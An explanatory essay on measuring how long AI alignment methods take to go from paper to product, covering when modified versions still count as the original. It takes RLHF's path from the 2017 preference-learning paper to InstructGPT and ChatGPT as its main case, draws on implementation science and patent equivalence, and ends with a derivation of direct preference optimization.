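# When a modified alignment method counts as adoption of the original proposal

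## What adoption lag is and why variants complicate it

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI model behave as its developers or users intend. Researchers usually describe a method in a paper, and a company releases a model that uses it sometime before or after. The adoption lag is the time from the paper to the release. If a company uses the method exactly as published, the lag is fairly easy to look up. But companies usually change a method before using it, so someone has to decide whether the changed version is still the original method or a new one with its own starting date.

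Deliberative alignment shows how much that decision can matter. In this method, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) came out on 20 December 2024, after the company had already used the method on publicly available models. The first was o1-preview, whose system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) is dated 12 September (OpenAI, 2024). The full o1 model followed on 5 December, and in its system card OpenAI (2024) credited deliberative alignment for the model's ability to reason about safety policies. Counted from its own publication, the method has a lag of minus 99 days if adoption is dated to o1-preview, or minus 15 days if it is dated to o1.

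The lag can also be counted from constitutional AI, which Anthropic, a rival company, published in December 2022. In that method, a model critiques, revises and compares outputs according to written principles. Deliberative alignment also puts a written set of rules at the centre of training. The blog commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* told readers to note both the similarities with Anthropic's method and the differences. If deliberative alignment is a version of constitutional AI, the lag is about two years. The choice of original method therefore affects the answer far more than the choice of release, which changes it by 84 days.

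Adoption lag is the time from the date of a method's proposal to the date of its deployment. A proposal is the first public description of a method. Deployment is the first release, to users outside the company, of a model trained with the method. A variant is a method that seems to derive from an earlier one, called the parent proposal, but changes, drops or adds something. A lineage judgement is a decision about whether a variant counts as a version of its parent.

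The word "public" in the first definition matters because a company can invent a method, use it in a product and publish it afterwards, which makes the lag negative. A lag like this depends on when the company chose to publish. It is almost no use for measuring how long an outside idea takes to get into a product, which is what most people who ask about lags want to know.

### Why people want the number

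People mostly want to know the adoption lag so they can plan research. Suppose someone expects very powerful AI in three years. If alignment ideas take five years to get from a paper into a product, a new idea published today will arrive too late, and the effort might be better spent on getting existing ideas into use. If ideas take six months to reach a product, there is still time to look for better ones.

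johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, put a figure on it. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers argue about their work, and its estimate is that at any given time it would take about 18 months to implement the best current idea, do some basic tests and deploy it. The conclusion drawn from this is that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) should change what researchers work on only if they give a real chance of takeoff within about 18 months. Anyone who expects a longer wait should keep building basic understanding and searching for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether the wait is 10 years or 100.

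The 18-month figure is not based on data. When a commenter asked for the reasoning, johnswentworth answered that relatively complicated software projects generally take about that long, and that those that run over have usually hit unsolved research problems or bad management. The figure is also an upper bound. The post's guess for the true time is under six months, and the rest is an allowance for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Another commenter asked what would follow if the real figure were five years, and johnswentworth accepted that forecasts would then matter out to about five years. The same commenter added that if AGI is near, shortening the gap should itself be a priority, for instance by paying engineers to build the best current idea into production models.

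The argument depends on the size of the 18-month figure, which past adoption lags can check only imperfectly. The 18 months begin when a competent team picks up an idea. Adoption lag begins earlier, when the idea becomes public, so it also includes the years when no company wanted the idea and any further research needed before it worked on a new kind of model. A long adoption lag can therefore occur even when the engineering is fast. For researchers outside the large companies, the full lag is probably the more useful figure, because they have little say over when a company picks up the idea.

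Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, questioned whether a long wait makes research worthless. The post argues that AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves, and that people will be able to direct them to existing lines of work that are in a form that can be handed over. Even a very incomplete agenda could then serve as a prompt. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. On this view, it can be reasonable to work now on theory in fields such as decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what goals and agency are), even if human effort alone would not make it practical for decades.

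In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic objected that somebody has to choose to spend the AI workforce on a given agenda, so an agenda that the leaders of AI companies do not respect will probably make no progress. johnswentworth disagreed because outside researchers can buy access to nearly the best models and run the work themselves. Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still hold most of the computing power. Charbel-Raphaël granted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful, since it takes time away from policy or safety work on existing systems. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, so both the factor of ten and the 18 months are guesses.

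If Vladimir_Nesov is right, it becomes harder to avoid judging whether one method descends from another. An AI system that turns an unfinished agenda into a working technique will produce something quite unlike what the humans wrote. Whether the early work had any effect then depends on whether the finished technique counts as its descendant.

### How human-feedback training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of an alignment method that went from a research paper into widely used products. Developers also describe their newer methods in relation to it.

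A large language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. This makes it fluent, but it won't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The paper's diagram shows the procedure in three steps, but it is easier to follow as four.

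The first stage is supervised tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The data are noisy, since two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

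In the third step the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number should be high for answers that people like. To get from "this person preferred answer one to answer two" to a numerical score, the developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives it in essentially this form:

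$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that answer $y$ gets. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $e$ is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and the left-hand side is the probability that a person shown both answers prefers the first. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where a gap in points predicts how often the stronger player wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

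The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation, learned from a limited set of answers. A language model under enough pressure will find strange answers that score well and that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from where the model started, and the quantity they try to maximise is

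$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from that collection and the answers the model writes to them, so the first term inside the large brackets gives the average score. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the result of supervised tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over the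 trained model's answers. The developers choose $\beta$, which sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that answer needs an extra 0.23 points of reward to offset the penalty.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added one more term, which kept rewarding the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made it worse on some standard language tests. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

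### The dates for RLHF

The usual parent proposal is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017). People watched pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned from their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent trained against that model. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ouyang and colleagues changed the setting and many details, but they cited this work and described their own as a direct application of RLHF to language models, so there is little dispute about the lineage.

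OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in the company's API, the interface through which outside developers use its models. OpenAI called this the first application of its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, followed on 30 November 2022. The natural figure for RLHF's adoption lag is four years and seven months, from June 2017 to January 2022.

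The January date needs a qualification. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to the announcement that the models in the API used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one it had just described, and later explained the difference in an index of its models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the entry for text-davinci-001, the InstructGPT model of that period. OpenAI trained it with a method called FeedME, which is supervised tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. This method uses human judgement to select the training data but has no reinforcement learning step. The next model, text-davinci-002, had the same kind of training. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries for that model and its successor, text-davinci-003,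 and only the entry for text-davinci-003 lists PPO and reward models. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in late November 2022, within days of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had already released a first version of InstructGPT in its API as a beta in January 2021. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the early versions were trained only on demonstrations.

| Release counted as deployment | Date | Training | Lag from June 2017 |
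|---|---|---|---|
| First InstructGPT beta | January 2021 | Human-written answers only | 43 months |
| InstructGPT as API default | January 2022 | Human-written answers and top-rated model outputs | 55 months |
| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | November 2022 | Reward model and reinforcement learning | 65 months |

The beta is hard to defend as a deployment of RLHF, because imitating demonstrations is only the first of the four steps. January 2022 is the right date for OpenAI's own claim that its alignment research had reached customers. If the released model itself must have gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model, the right date is November 2022, ten months later.

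The starting date is also uncertain. Christiano and colleagues wrote that others had considered the basic approach before, and that their algorithm followed work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They saw their own contribution as making the approach work with modern deep learning on much harder tasks. Counted from 2012, RLHF took about a decade to reach a product. The count could also start later, since Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure from Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who had already applied RLHF to text. Counted from the 2020 paper, the wait until January 2022 was between one and two years, which is close to what johnswentworth allowed for the engineering alone.

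## When a changed method is still the same method

The lags of 55 and 65 months for RLHF both assume that OpenAI's language models used the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. Few people would dispute this, even though OpenAI had changed most of the details by the time it trained InstructGPT. RLHF is therefore a good test for any rule about when a changed method still counts, because a rule that gets this easy case wrong is unlikely to help with a disputed one.

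"Adoption" has three obvious readings. Under the strict reading, a company has adopted a method only if it kept every element the original paper described. Under the core-element reading, it must have kept the elements without which the method would no longer be that method. Under the purpose reading, it need only have kept the method's aim.

### What changed between 2017 and InstructGPT

The 2017 algorithm trained the agent and the reward model at the same time. While the agent practised, the software kept sending people new pairs of clips to compare, so the reward kept changing and people kept judging what the agent had recently learned to do.

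InstructGPT's training has the same basic steps, but almost everything else is different. People compare outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher.

| Element | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Atari games and simulated robots | Written instructions of many kinds |
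| Starting point | An agent with random weights | GPT-3, tuned on human-written answers |
| What people judged | Clips of one to two seconds | Whole answers |
| Form of the judgement | Better of two clips, or a tie | Ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reward model's output | A reward at every step | One score for the finished answer |
| When people gave labels | Throughout training | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
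| Penalty for drifting | None | Applied at every token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO |

The timing of the labels is the most awkward difference, because Christiano and colleagues had tested it. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent did badly. In Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning.

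Results from later work on text were more mixed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two schedules on GPT-2. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continuing labels 71% of the time. For continuing passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, the two schedules came out about even. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dropped continuous collection. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained between batches. This was part of an effort to improve the labels, because labellers in the 2019 project had often liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Ouyang and colleagues, who followed these two papers, noted that they could repeat the cycle of labelling and training, but most of their comparisons involved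 outputs of models that had only had supervised tuning.

Ziegler and colleagues added the drift penalty in 2019, borrowing it from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They used it to stop the model from settling on a few repetitive outputs and to keep it close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. A penalty of this kind would have made little sense in 2017, because an agent that starts with random weights has no earlier behaviour worth preserving. But Christiano and colleagues had already reported that collecting labels during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, and the penalty later largely took over this role.

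The supervised stage is a bigger departure from the original method than it looks. Christiano and colleagues required their method to work on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body. InstructGPT's training begins with demonstrations, and these account for much of the improvement over GPT-3. Contractors preferred the supervised models' answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Reinforcement learning then improved the results further.

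The length of the sample that people judge has also changed between papers. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of an agent. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach in 2017 but used short clips. They presented this as a notable difference because it let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. InstructGPT's contractors judged complete answers, so on this point InstructGPT is closer to the 2012 work than to the 2017 work.

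### Testing the three readings

On the strict reading, OpenAI did not adopt the 2017 method in InstructGPT, because every row of the table records a change. Even if the change of task is excused, the starting point, the timing of the labels and the drift penalty would each disqualify InstructGPT. The best-known success in alignment research would then have no adoption lag, because the method was never adopted. By the same rule, Ziegler and colleagues would not count as adopting the method of Christiano and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues would not count as adopting either earlier method.

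Someone checking whether a published result holds up should copy the experiment as closely as possible, since any change could explain a different outcome. But a company building a product has no reason to copy a method that closely, so almost nothing will count as adoption under a measure that requires it.

The purpose reading has the opposite fault, because it counts different methods as the same. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could write down as a reward function, but plenty of other techniques have that aim. Before 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning to train summarisers against ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, so they used an available measure instead. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising their reward model gave better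 summaries, in people's judgement, than optimising ROUGE. A purpose reading would count the two approaches as the same method.

The purpose reading has worse problems outside language models. Stiennon and colleagues traced their reward modelling to research on search engines that learned to rank results from users' clicks. If only the aim matters, a search engine tuned on clicks counts as an adoption of RLHF, even though it came years before the paper that proposed the method. The purpose could be stated more narrowly, for instance as learning a reward from comparisons by non-experts. But each added condition is a piece of the method, and with enough of them the purpose reading becomes a core-element reading.

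The core-element reading does best here, but its result depends entirely on which elements are chosen as the core. Suppose the core of RLHF is that people compare outputs, a separate model learns a reward from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning optimises the main model against that reward. Then InstructGPT as Ouyang and colleagues described it qualifies, but FeedME, the supervised method behind the models OpenAI was serving in January 2022, does not. The date of deployment is then November 2022 and the lag is 65 months, which seems reasonable. However, nothing so far justifies leaving out the continuing labels that Christiano and colleagues thought necessary.

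### What other fields offer

Researchers who study how new practices spread faced this problem long before AI companies did. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose *Diffusion of Innovations* shaped the field, used the word re-invention for the degree to which users change an innovation while adopting and implementing it. By this definition, an innovation can be changed and still count as adopted, and the amount of change can be measured. *What is being Reinvented?* (Bui, 2013) describes two ways to measure it. A researcher can count the elements that differ from the innovation's core, or assess how far the adopted version departs from the one its promoters recommend.

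Bui also found that researchers disagreed about whether users alter only the practice or the underlying concept too. Bui proposed separating ideas, objects and practices. For example, a company may keep the idea of a data warehouse, a central store for all its records, but use the store for purposes its designers never intended. In those terms, OpenAI kept an idea from 2017 (learn the reward from people's comparisons) and changed most of the practice.

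Rogers's definition assumes that the users and the inventors are different people. That fits a farmer who alters a planting technique, but it fits RLHF less well because Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper.

Researchers in implementation science, the study of how tested treatments and programmes get into ordinary practice, have examined the boundary between a modified method and a different one in more detail. Stirman, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a framework and coding system for modifications and adaptations*, classified 258 changes to health and social programmes described in 32 articles. Of the changes to content, about a third were small adjustments, 29% added something and 15% removed something. They noted that reported changes range from slightly different wording to the removal of core components.

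A later version of the scheme added a test for whether a change goes too far. Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019), in *The FRAME*, asked users to record when a change happened, who decided on it and why, and whether it was consistent with fidelity. A change is consistent if it preserves the core elements that the treatment needs to work. To identify these elements, they suggested looking at earlier studies and any evaluation data, and asking the treatment's developer. They also included an "unknown" code for cases where neither theory nor evidence settles whether an element is core. A table of adoption dates could use a similar code.

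Some researchers are less permissive. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* (2025) rejects the idea that local users should adapt a treatment to suit themselves, and treats fidelity to the essential components as the minimum for claiming to use it. *A general framework for fidelity assessment* illustrates this with the plan-do-study-act cycle, a routine for improving services. The plans can concern anything and a cycle can last days or years, but a team that skips the study step isn't running the cycle. This is still a core-element reading, much looser than a strict one, because it allows the plans and timing to vary freely.

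All of this assumes that a core exists and that someone can find it. *How can we adapt complex population health interventions for new contexts?* (Evans, Moore and colleagues, 2020) reports on a panel of 16 academics and one policymaker who met in London in July 2019 to discuss adapting health programmes to new settings. The panel questioned whether anyone can separate core components from the rest, since designers would presumably have left out any component that did nothing to support the way the programme was meant to work. Some members also objected that a programme's effects depend on its surroundings. Compliance with the UK's smoking bans of 2006 and 2007 was high, perhaps because years of campaigning had prepared the public, and a list of the law's components would not include that campaigning.

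A change that looks peripheral can matter. The organisers of a Swedish version of an American family programme doubled the number of children in each session, which saved money and made the programme easier to run. Copeland, Littlecott and colleagues (2021), in *The what, why and when of adapting interventions for new contexts*, cited this as a change that probably altered the dynamics of the sessions and made them less effective.

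Copeland and colleagues also interviewed 37 people, most of them researchers who had adapted health programmes. Many talked about an "essence" or "heart" that an adapted programme must not lose. Some meant the mechanism that produces the benefit, while others meant the main components or the way staff deliver them, and a few included the setting. One interviewee asked where adaptation stops and a new programme begins, and another thought that nothing in public health starts from scratch.

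von Thiele Schwarz, Förberg and colleagues (2018), in *Colliding ideals*, heard something similar from 20 Swedish researchers who had tested foreign treatments in Sweden. One compared a treatment to a beef stew. The cook can change the seasoning or add a vegetable, but with fish in place of the beef it becomes a fish stew, even if the tomato sauce stays. It's a good analogy, but it depends on everyone knowing which ingredient is the beef. The same researchers said that original papers seldom describe the core components, that hardly anyone tests them, and that studies which take a treatment apart to see what works are scarce. A third of the adapted treatments in the sample had lost a component.

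The usual reply is to define the core by what each part does and let its form vary. Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues (2019) explained this distinction in *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of 35 sets of guidance. The functions are the mechanisms and principles through which a programme works, and the form is its particular content and delivery. For example, a lecture and a leaflet might both teach patients about their illness. Most of the people Copeland and colleagues interviewed tended to favour this approach, and so did the London panel, although the panel admitted that nobody yet knew quite how to apply it.

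The reply has some force when applied to RLHF. Continuing labels and the drift penalty both protect against a model that exploits its reward model, so if function is what counts, InstructGPT kept that part of the 2017 method in a different form. But a function can be described at any level of generality, so the reply needs some limit on how broad the description can be. "Protect the reward model from exploitation" is fairly specific, whereas "make the model do what people want" would let in everything the purpose reading lets in.

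### Equivalence in patent law

US patent law has a rule for deciding when a changed invention still counts as the original. Each claim in a patent lists the elements of the invention, and a competitor infringes by using every element listed. Courts also apply the doctrine of equivalents, under which a substitute can count as the element it replaces. Otherwise, anyone could copy an invention and avoid infringement by swapping a single element.

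*Graver Tank v. Linde Air Products* (1950) is the classic case. Linde had patented a welding flux, a material that protects the metal as it is welded, and the relevant claims called for silicates of alkaline earth metals. Linde's own product used calcium and magnesium. The competitor's flux replaced magnesium with manganese, which is not an alkaline earth metal, so the claims did not literally cover it. The Supreme Court still upheld the finding of infringement. It asked whether the substitute performs substantially the same function, in substantially the same way, to obtain the same result. It also gave weight to whether people skilled in the field would have known the two ingredients were interchangeable.

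*Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997) tightened the rule. The patent covered a way of purifying dyes at a pH between about 6 and 9, and the competitor had worked at a pH of 5. The Court kept the doctrine but required judges to apply it to each element of a claim separately. They may not ask whether two inventions are alike overall, because that could lead them to ignore an element. The Court also confirmed a limit on patent holders who had narrowed a claim to get the patent. Hilton Davis had added the pH range after the examiner pointed to an earlier process that worked above 9, so it could not use equivalence to cover a pH above 9. Its reason for adding the lower limit was unclear, and the Court sent the case back to a lower court.

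The same exercise can be applied to the 2017 paper by treating its description of the algorithm as a claim. Replacing TRPO with PPO is easy to count as equivalent, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm would do. Collecting rankings instead of pairwise comparisons is also easy to count, because Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs before training on it.

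The drift penalty is harder to judge. It has much the same function as continuing labels and achieves a similar result, but in a different way. The penalty discourages new behavior in the main model, whereas fresh labels train the reward model on that behavior after it appears. The substitution probably fails the "way" part of the test, so InstructGPT falls outside the claim if continuing labels were part of it.

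The element-by-element comparison and the question of how a part works both carry over well to alignment methods. They make it much harder to defend a weak case by describing its purpose vaguely. The limit on patent holders also has a rough counterpart. Researchers who distinguish their method from older work by some element can't easily treat that element as optional later. Taken literally, this would count against InstructGPT, because Christiano and colleagues had distinguished their work from that of Akrour and colleagues by its use of short clips. That seems too harsh, because the clips were meant to save human time on long runs of a game, and most written answers are short enough to read in full.

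Other parts of the doctrine don't transfer to research papers. A paper has no patent claims, so somebody has to write them afterwards, usually knowing which later methods they will cover. After *Warner-Jenkinson*, a company can infringe by equivalence even if it had never heard of the patent. An adoption lag, however, depends on whether the company got the method from the paper. If it had worked out the same technique with no knowledge of the 2017 paper, its release wouldn't show how long the paper took to reach a product. An infringing product can also be a patentable improvement, but that concerns credit more than whether the methods are the same.

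### Deciding what is core

Someone still has to decide which elements go into the claim. The evidence can come from what the originators said they were doing, experiments that remove parts, or how practitioners use the method's name.

In the abstract of the published 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their approach separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. They also credited the separate reward model with cutting the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. By their own account, the learned reward is central. This evidence is useful because it dates from before anyone knew what the variants would look like. It is limited because the same paper also contains the requirement about tasks people can't demonstrate and the conclusion that feedback must continue during training, and InstructGPT fits neither very well.

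Originators can also have a stake in whether a variant counts as the same method. Evans and colleagues warned that developers who hope for an internationally recognised brand may be biased when they judge changes to their own programme. They also noticed a double standard in which developers' changes are called "adaptation" and everyone else's are called "tinkering" or "drift". Ouyang and colleagues, who included two of RLHF's originators, called InstructGPT a direct application of RLHF. Those two were well placed to judge, although they were not neutral.

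Removal experiments seem a more objective way to identify a method's core. Christiano and colleagues ran six. Collecting labels only at the start of training seriously harmed performance. Choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores for the robots, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. Going by these results alone, collecting labels throughout training belongs in the core of RLHF, but comparisons belong there only for some tasks.

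Later experiments on text suggest otherwise. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training helped with summaries but made no clear difference to style. Stiennon and colleagues dropped this step and still trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Such experiments measure how much a part contributes on a particular task with a particular model. A part can be essential to performance in one setting and dispensable in another, as Stirman and colleagues observed of treatments moved to a new population. The originators' tests also used simulated labels instead of human ones, so those tests could not show whether the human judge was essential.

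Health researchers who favour strict fidelity would ask for stronger evidence. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation* proposes that a measure of a method's essential components should correlate with outcomes at 0.7 or better. Of its two example therapies, one reached 0.3 and the other reached 0.61, with higher scores linked to less reoffending. Both are established therapies with years of data, so alignment methods are unlikely to do better soon.

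Usage is the easiest evidence to collect. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, describes the 2017 contribution as a framework that learns a reward function from preferences. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a technique that uses human preferences as a reward signal. Neither description mentions continuing labels, short clips or random starting weights. Usage reflects what people who build these systems think they inherited, but relying on it can be circular, because a company that calls its new technique RLHF changes the usage. OpenAI did this for the FeedME models in its January 2022 announcement.

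In both the originators' account of RLHF and later usage, the core of the method is learning a reward from human comparisons and then optimising it. In experiments, continuing to collect labels during training mattered a great deal in games and less, or not at all, in some language tasks. It seems fair to leave continued labelling out of the core for language models and to record it as a changed element. A critic can still count it as core, but would then have to say that InstructGPT used a different method. In less familiar cases it makes sense to give the originators' account the most weight, because it can't have been adjusted to fit the variant, and to use experiments mainly where they tested the same kind of model. Where the evidence conflicts or is missing, "unknown" is a better entry than a confident guess.

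For the later cases, the comparison with RLHF comes down to four elements:

- Who judges. In RLHF, people compare the model's outputs.
- How the judgement is stored. RLHF puts it in a separate reward model, which can score answers that no person has seen.
- How the model is optimised. In RLHF the model writes new answers during training, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that score well.
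- What the model is shown. InstructGPT's contractors worked from written instructions about what makes a good answer, but the model itself saw only users' prompts and had to pick up the standard from its scores.

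## Direct preference optimization as a version of human-feedback training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons of answers, as RLHF does, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective and presented it as a simpler way to optimise that objective.

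If DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, as "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" claims, then it is arguably just RLHF with a different optimiser, and models trained with it count as adoptions of RLHF. But DPO drops two of the four elements listed above, and later work has found conditions under which the two methods produce different models.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

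RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that a formula gives this model for any reward function.

For a single prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over the answers the model writes. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into something to minimise:

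$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the expression in the denominator. Such a divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model would simply copy the denominator. The denominator isn't quite a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)$, fixes this. $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the model in training, so it has no effect on which model is best. That model is

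$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results. Researchers knew the formula before DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

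$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Let $s^*(y)$ stand for $\log\left(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$, which is positive when the best model gives answer $y$ more often than the reference model does. The formula then becomes

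$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[s^*(y_1)-s^*(y_2)\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The reward no longer appears. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjust it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, the loss to minimise is

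$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\right]\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of compared pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, and $s_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as before with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Computing the loss takes only the probabilities that two models assign to two existing answers, which is a few lines of code. Each update pushes towards the preferred answer and away from the other, and it pushes harder when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

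They called $\beta s_\theta(y)$ the implicit reward and proved, under mild assumptions, that it can represent any reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model.

### What DPO keeps and what it drops

| Element | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People compare answers | The same |
| How the judgement is stored | In a separate reward model | In the language model itself, measured against the reference model |
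| How the model is optimised | Reinforcement learning on answers it writes during training | Supervised training on answers already in the dataset |
| What the model is shown | Prompts, but not the labelling instructions | The same |

DPO also keeps the RLHF objective, at least on paper. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the online textbook, describes DPO and its relatives as solving that objective with "literally the same data". On this view, the objective and the data define the method, and how to solve for the objective is an engineering choice, much like choosing between TRPO and PPO. Lambert had already taken this position in late 2023, writing in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that DPO is closer to RLHF than RLHF is to traditional reinforcement learning.

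ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* argues that reinforcement learning brings in no human judgement that DPO lacks. No person looks at the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning, and everything the reward model has learned about people's preferences came from the original comparisons.

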